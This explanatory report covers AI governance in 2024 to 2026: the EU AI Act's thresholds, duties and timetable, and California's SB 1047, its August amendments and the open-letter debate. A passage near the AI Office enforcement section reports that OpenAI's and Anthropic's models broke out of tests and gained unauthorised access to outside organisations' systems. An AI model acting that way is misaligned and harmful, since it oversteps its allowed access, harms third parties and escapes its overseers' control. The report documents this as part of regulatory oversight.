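# AI governance in August 2024: the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and the first US testing agreements

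## The rules in place on 1 August 2024 and the start of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 but did not yet apply. The United States had no statute on advanced AI models at the time. At the end of the month, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which the governor vetoed in September. On 29 August, the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests AI models, announced that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to give it access to their models.

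### American rules in the summer of 2024

The United States had voluntary commitments from companies and an executive order. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the White House, and eight more joined that September. The companies agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to guard unreleased model parameters against theft. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to work on ways of marking AI-generated content. No regulator enforced the commitments and there were no penalties for breaking them, so a company that did so risked little beyond its reputation.

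President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had some legal force because it drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the security of the model's parameters and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order gave the government no power to stop a release and set no standard that a model had to meet. A president could revoke it without Congress, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

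### Training compute as a legal threshold

The figure of 10^26 refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). The factor is six because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program corrects the error. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released nine days before the AI Act entered into force, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above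 the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26.

The Act counts the operations used in training because lawmakers wanted to single out the most capable models, and capability is hard to define in a statute. There was no agreed test for it, and a model can be tested only once it exists. *Recital 112*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance, so they can tell early whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, within two weeks of knowing. Research on scaling since 2020 had also found that a language model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, which made compute a reasonable stand-in for capability.

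Training compute is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, models can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss some models it should cover, while it may cover a large model only because it was trained inefficiently. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the threshold should therefore be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with capability benchmarks. Developers of models above the threshold can contest their classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, which include the number of parameters and the quality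 or size of the data set.

### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act concerns uses of AI, which it sorts by risk. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) give a fair idea of the range:

- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and AI-enabled video games carry no duties under the Act. Most AI systems belong here.
- **Transparency duties.** A chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and certain AI-generated content needs a label.
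- **High risk.** Software that helps to choose job applicants, or AI-based medical software, must meet requirements on risk mitigation, data quality, information for users and human oversight.
- **Banned.** "Social scoring" of people by governments or companies is unlawful.

This scheme is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks. The same model may draft a poem in one product and rank job applicants in another. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for the developers of such models, whom it calls providers. Guidelines from July 2025 define general-purpose models as those trained with over 10^23 operations and capable of generating language, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). Providers must keep technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright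 policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation duties do not apply to free open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, unless they pose systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and hence systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss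 of control. The American order required developers to report what they had found but not to act on it, and its compute threshold was ten times higher.

The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

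The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems built on those models, but the AI Office supervises a system when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's own institutions use.

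### In force, but not yet applicable

EU law distinguishes between the date a regulation enters into force and the date its duties apply. The AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force 20 days later, on 1 August. It was then law in every member state without national parliaments having to copy it into their own statutes, and only another EU law could change its deadlines. The periods leading up to those deadlines began on 1 August. But a company selling a recruitment tool, or even a social scoring system, had no new duties under the Act that day.

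Critics of the AI Act had two main worries at this point. One was that it would hurt European firms. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, had signed an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness without dealing effectively with the risks. The other was that foreign companies would keep products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU, and in July Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Neither decision is strong evidence against the AI Act, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's difficulty was mainly with data protection rules on training material.

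The Commission answered that the law was proportionate and that certainty would help business. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the Act would "give business and innovators clear rules and certainty", as quoted in JURIST's *EU artificial intelligence act officially enters into force*. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, called it a launchpad for European AI startups in the press release that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished. The Commission could also point out that most AI systems carried no obligations. This is a good reply to a firm that makes spam filters, but a weaker one to a firm in the high-risk tier, whose costs depended on technical standards that did not yet exist.

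### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The standards came late, and businesses asked for a pause in the summer of 2025. The Commission refused in July but proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November. The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have applied. Its opening recitals attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, so the critics of 2024 had been at least partly right on this point.

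The table compares the original dates from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* with the outcome, which is taken mainly from the amended version in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Part of the Act | Date in the 2024 text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | Applied on time; further bans followed on 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applied on time to new models; older models have until August 2027 |
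| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Available on time |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Mostly applied on time |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The one narrow exception among the transparency duties was for generators of synthetic content already on the market before 2 August 2026. They had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

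The Omnibus loosened some rules and tightened others. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They apply to systems intended for that purpose, and to systems whose provider has no reasonable safeguards against such output when it is foreseeable and reproducible. The Omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold.

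### General-purpose models in late 2026

The delay thus did not affect the duties that matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The code of practice for these models, a voluntary document that sets out how a provider can comply, was late. The Commission had expected it by April 2025, but it came out that July, about three weeks before the duties applied. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the law's requirements and find its own way to show that it does.

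For a year the duties applied but could not be enforced. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order measures against risks, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. In European Commission guidance, the office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and reserves these powers for cases the dialogues do not resolve. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and dealt mostly with safety and copyright, a Commission spokesman said in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission counted 34 people in the office's compliance team and 38 in its safety team at the end of July, according to Soares's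 report.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it later asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU has little capacity to check claims about compute or test results.

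It is not clear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models were being tested when they got out. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this difficulty in October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, to open that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson, however, said that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

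## What SB 1047 required and how it was amended in August

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May and sent it to the Assembly.

The bill made the developers of very large AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let developers judge for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, without a licence or the state's approval. California's attorney general could sue them if they broke the rules.

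### Which models the bill covered

A model trained from scratch was a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order, and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then had all the duties of a developer.

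The cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, training a new model at the compute threshold of 10^26 operations would cost exactly $100 million, so the cost test could exclude models above that threshold only if the price fell below one dollar. From 2027 a state department, the Government Operations Agency, was to update the compute thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

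Four invented models show how the tests work:

| Model | Training | Cost of compute | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From scratch, 2 × 10^26 operations | $200 million | Yes |
| B | From scratch, 1.5 × 10^26 operations, at lower prices | $90 million | No, it costs too little |
| C | Model A, fine-tuned with 4 × 10^25 operations | $40 million | Yes |
| D | Model A, fine-tuned with 10^24 operations | $1 million | No, it fails both tests |

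The largest version of Llama 3.1 was well below the threshold. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, described its target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

A startup that made model D would have had no duties, but the developer of model A still had to consider what others might do with its model. Many of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives", such as exact copies and copies combined with other software. Copies with a smaller amount of fine-tuning were meant to count too, but the August amendments also applied the $10 million minimum to this category. Under a literal reading of the bill, model D was therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, but it might not have mattered much, because the developer of model A had to test for the risks of later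 fine-tuning anyway, and harm that model A "materially enabled" still counted.

### Critical harm

The duties concerned only "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

1. Mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them.
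3. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and the fourth kind left a good deal to the courts.

The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second was harm caused by a larger software system that included the model, if the model had not materially contributed to the system's ability to cause it. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled. For example, a developer would not be liable if a criminal altered its model to make a weapon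 but could have made the weapon just as well without the model.

### What developers had to do

Some duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as state hackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. Copies that others had downloaded were not under the developer's control, so this duty did not rule out releasing an open-weight model.

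The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol for managing the risk of critical harm. The protocol had to set out protective measures, a testing procedure, and the conditions for a full shutdown. The tests had to cover what others might do to the model after its release, such as removing its safeguards. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish it. The developer could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the attorney general could demand the full version.

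Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. It also could not use the model internally, for example to write its own software, unless the use was for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

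"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it and how rigorously it investigated the risks. It would also have compared the protocol with those of other companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, but the comparison would have made it risky for a company to be less careful than its competitors.

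Other duties continued for as long as a model was in use. From 1 January 2026, developers had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the audit report, again with redactions. The state's binding audit rules were not due until a year later, so the first audits would have relied on general best practice. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and then every year. The statement had to include an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them.

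Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's parameters, the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. An incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The duty applied whether or not the model had been released, so it could have applied to test incidents like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, which the AI Act may not cover.

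### Employees, computing clusters and CalCompute

Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or the state labour commissioner, or punish them for doing so. Employees had the same protection if they reported a model that they had good reason to think posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered by the bill and the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each person who complained monthly updates on their response.

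The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. A cluster with the minimum capacity would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for a large training run.

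Finally, the bill proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing service, preferably housed within the University of California, that would give more people access to large-scale computing. It provided only for a 14-member group to design the service and report to the legislature by 1 January 2026, and the group's work depended on funding in a later state budget.

### The penalties

Suppose that the developer of model A neglects one of its duties in 2026 and someone dies as a result. The maximum civil penalty is a percentage of the cost of the compute used to train the model, at the average cloud prices of the time:

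- first violation: 10% × $200 million = $20 million
- any later violation: 30% × $200 million = $60 million

The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and legal costs, so the developer might have to pay far more than $20 million after a catastrophe. The AI Act's fines can be much larger for a big company. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million, without having to show that anyone was harmed.

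### The amendments of 15 August

The bill had already changed considerably by August. The Senate's early versions exempted a developer from many of the duties if it determined before training that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee removed this exemption and added a requirement for audits starting in 2028.

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3, with many amendments. Anthropic had asked for changes, and Crouse (2024) credited the company in her headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

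The amended text appeared in print on 19 August. The table compares it with the 3 July version, using the texts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

| Subject | 3 July | 19 August |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; the Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks under a nine-member board |
| Yearly compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no perjury penalty |
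| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties for developers | Possible without any harm | Mainly for actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | The same, but only above $10 million |
| Safety and security protocol | Full copy to the division | Redacted copy to the public; full copy to the attorney general on request |
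| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Prices | Developers and cluster operators must publish uniform prices | No such duty |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, was one of the bill's three sponsors. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division was removed because of worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The amended bill gave the agency three of the division's tasks: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. The division would also have reviewed developers' yearly filings and published summaries of its findings. Under the amended bill, the filings would go to the attorney general, and no specialist body would be responsible for reviewing them.

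The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted attention from the result to the developer's conduct. The July text required the protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After a disaster, a prosecutor might have argued that the outcome showed the assurance had been inadequate. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have a better defence, even if the model had behaved in a way nobody expected. Calvin cited this unpredictability as a reason for the change, and pointed out that courts already knew the reasonable care standard from other cases. The difference may have been smaller than it looked, since the July text already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

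Removing the perjury provision mattered to the executives who would sign the filings, because perjury is a crime. Calvin noted that existing law still prohibited submitting false documents to public agencies. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning protected people who build on open-weight models. Without it, the state could have lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning after 2027 until it covered small companies.

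Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier, and auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations could be fined. The public would be able to read at least part of the protocols. The August text also extended the July text's ban on commercial or public use of a dangerous model to most internal use. But the ban now required an unreasonable risk that the model "will", rather than "can", cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers also no longer had to specify their exact tests before training, only to record them before release.

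### The floor amendments of 22 August

The Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August, on the floor. These changes concerned the Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The two members chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly now had to be academics with expertise in AI. All members had to be independent, could serve for no more than eight consecutive years, and could not have a financial interest in any company that the board regulated. The ban on financial interests would have made it harder to fill the seat reserved for the AI industry. The thresholds, duties and penalties stayed the same as on 19 August.

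### What the state could still do before any harm

After the amendments, a developer that failed to write a protocol or hire an auditor would have faced the 10% penalty only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Some smaller penalties did not depend on harm. Cluster operators that failed to check their customers could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Auditors could have faced similar fines, and a developer that retaliated against a whistleblower could have faced a penalty under the state's labour code.

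The most important remaining power was injunctive relief, a court order to do or stop doing something. The attorney general could seek one over any violation, for instance to make a developer write the missing protocol or delay a release until it had assessed the model. The July text had allowed such orders only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August amendments broadened the power by deleting that condition. They also deleted the explicit references to orders for shutting down or deleting a model, though nothing in the new text ruled out such orders.

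An injunction would still have been hard to get. Calvin wrote that California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". The attorney general might have met it with test results showing that a model could help build a biological weapon. A missing protocol or a late audit would have been less likely to meet it.

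## The arguments for and against SB 1047

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 argued mostly through open letters. Letters written before the bill was amended on 15 August were about a version with a new regulator, a perjury clause and penalties for breaches that had harmed nobody. Later letters were about the amended bill, though some of the objections hardly changed.

### Evidence and priorities

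Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, before the amendments. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy". She wrote that developers had no standardised tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm, yet their liability would depend on such tests. She also objected that the bill focused on mass casualties, despite little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to them, and largely ignored misinformation and discrimination, for which there was plenty of evidence.

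On the same day, three computer scientists and a law professor gave California's leaders the opposite advice. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The bill required no licence, relied on companies' own risk assessments, and did not make a company pay for a catastrophe it had taken proper care to prevent. The professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought that some could emerge within years. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is weak, since audits and lawyers cost money even if the danger never comes.

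Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August, also before the amendments. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he said that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the power grid or the banks, not "Terminator" scenarios. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. On standards, he said that the federal agency NIST had published a detailed draft on misuse in July, and that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never pass anything. He also listed nine other California bills on matters such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions, explaining that California considers related proposals one by one, while Congress often puts them into one package.

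Wiener had the stronger argument about priorities, because SB 1047 did not block the other bills. Lofgren's point about testing was harder to answer. Draft guidance on good practice is useful, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular model would help someone build a weapon. The amendments partly addressed her point, since a developer could take "reasonable care" even with imperfect tests. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, made this argument in the week after the amendments. Gandhi also pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance.

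Lofgren was not persuaded. On 19 August, after the amendments, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised several changes, especially the new public reporting, but still saw no sound evidence for the core of the bill. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. Such controls would work whichever model a criminal used, but would do little against a cyberattack, which needs no special materials.

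### Open-weight models and start-ups

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also had an AI start-up, objected to the bill on 6 August, before the amendments, in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024). She argued that it would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, although no developer can predict every use. Lofgren warned in her letter of 7 August that companies would probably stop publishing their models, and that small firms that cannot afford to train their own would lose access to them. Meta, the largest American company to publish its models, had complained in June of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla (2024) raised similar concerns in a letter to Wiener on 8 August,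 written with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that work with open models.

The critics also attacked the shutdown duty, which they called a "kill switch". Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Yoshua Bengio replied to Li on 15 August in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), which Wiener's office helped to place and which came out before the committee approved the amendments that day. He noted that the duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception made for open-weight developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had read the exception in the July text as covering only derivatives. The final text supported Bengio's reading. A start-up that rents access to a closed model already depends on the developer's willingness to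 keep it running.

Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote the longest of these letters on 2 August. In it, the firm disputed Wiener's claim that the bill would spare start-ups (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It wrote that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that the bill covered fine-tuning at any cost. The firm was right about fine-tuning, though the August amendments later added the $10 million minimum. Its fundraising argument was weaker, because the $100 million threshold applied to the cost of compute for one model, not to the money a company had raised.

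The firm also misapplied one of the thresholds. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that their number would at least triple within a year. But that threshold was for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and a new model had to exceed 10^26. The firm had better support for its prediction that the bill would cover more models over time. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a successor to Llama 3.1 would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months. Such a model would most likely come from a company as rich as Meta.

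Supporters answered that the bill asked developers to do much less about misuse than Li suggested. *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open reply by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that developers needed reasonable safeguards against a few very severe harms and did not have to predict every use. The "materially enabled" test also limited their liability for what others did with a model.

This protected most open-weight releases, but not every possible one. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and its developer cannot recall it. If tests showed that a future model would give real help to a bioterrorist, its developer might have been unable to publish it. Bengio accepted this, writing that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, and that a democratic process should decide how much risk was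 acceptable. Critics who thought openness itself made models safer could not accept it, and no amendment to the thresholds would have satisfied them.

Opponents made much the same arguments after the bill was amended on 15 August. Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford institute that Li co-directed, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance". On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill, partly because open-source developers might find it impossible to comply. A coalition that wrote to him on 27 August acknowledged the changes but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). Lofgren and Eshoo also objected that a developer could publish a model in another state and Californians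 could download it from there.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic was more concerned with what the state could do before any harm had occurred than with open models. On 23 July, before the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a regulator might prescribe the wrong safety measures. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy, but still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It wanted developers to choose their own measures, publish them and tell the truth about them. It also wanted a developer to share the liability if a poor safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

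The letter's answer to Li was that a court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests. This argument is stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones, whose users can undo that training.

The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the August text.

| Request of 23 July | Result in August |
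|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its tasks |
| Remove the perjury provision | Yes |
| Remove the rules on uniform prices | Yes |
| Before any harm, enforce only against imminent risks and missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols | In part: narrower penalties, but court orders possible over any violation |
| Exclude fine-tuning below $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | In part: $10 million only |
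| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, still 72 hours |
| Drop customer checks by operators of computing clusters | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the protocol | No |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, after the amendments. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text "halfway" between its own proposal and the original bill. Amodei wrote that the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but he was not certain of this and did not ask Newsom to sign.

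He saw three benefits. The bill would require every large developer to have a safety and security protocol and to be honest about it, whereas some companies had no protocol and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. It would make a developer's liability depend partly on the quality of its protocol, which would give developers a reason to write good ones. And it would force companies to invest in the young science of reducing AI risks, instead of spending only on more powerful models.

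Amodei's remaining concerns were mostly about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency would set binding rules for auditors, who would then judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. He did not expect this to bring back the prescriptive regulation that Anthropic had opposed, but the wording was ambiguous enough to worry him. He called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach". He also repeated Anthropic's objections to the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower rules. He thought all these burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state used its powers with restraint.

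Anthropic's letter is the most useful of the industry letters because the company would have had to comply with the bill and still listed its advantages. But Anthropic was not neutral. It already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so complying would have been easier for it than for a competitor without one.

### Democrats in Congress and Elon Musk

Wiener's most prominent political opponents came from his own party. On 15 August, before the committee approved the amendments, eight California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom, asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. The signers were Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They said the bill posed "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of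 California AI Bill*. They also argued that developers could hardly guarantee what users would do with a model without intruding on users' privacy, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined the bill's opponents on 16 August, the day after the amendments. *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024) called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and recommended Li's views instead. Politico suggested that Pelosi had another motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied in a radio interview with KQED that her position had anything to do with elections.

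Elon Musk unexpectedly supported the bill on 26 August, after the amendments, writing on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass SB 1047. He explained in the same post, quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, that he had favoured AI regulation for over 20 years, as he did for any technology that might endanger the public.

Musk also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, which had come out against the bill five days earlier. He had co-founded OpenAI, fallen out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued the company twice. His endorsement may have been partly a move against a rival, but xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis and would probably have had to comply with the bill as well, as Hetzner (2024) noted in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. xAI's later decision to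 sign only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also fits Musk's stated reason fairly well.

### California or Congress

OpenAI's letter to Wiener of 21 August, written after the amendments, dealt mainly with who should regulate. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that states would compete with them for the few specialists available. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China, and that SB 1047 would lead engineers to leave California. In its view, states could still legislate on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

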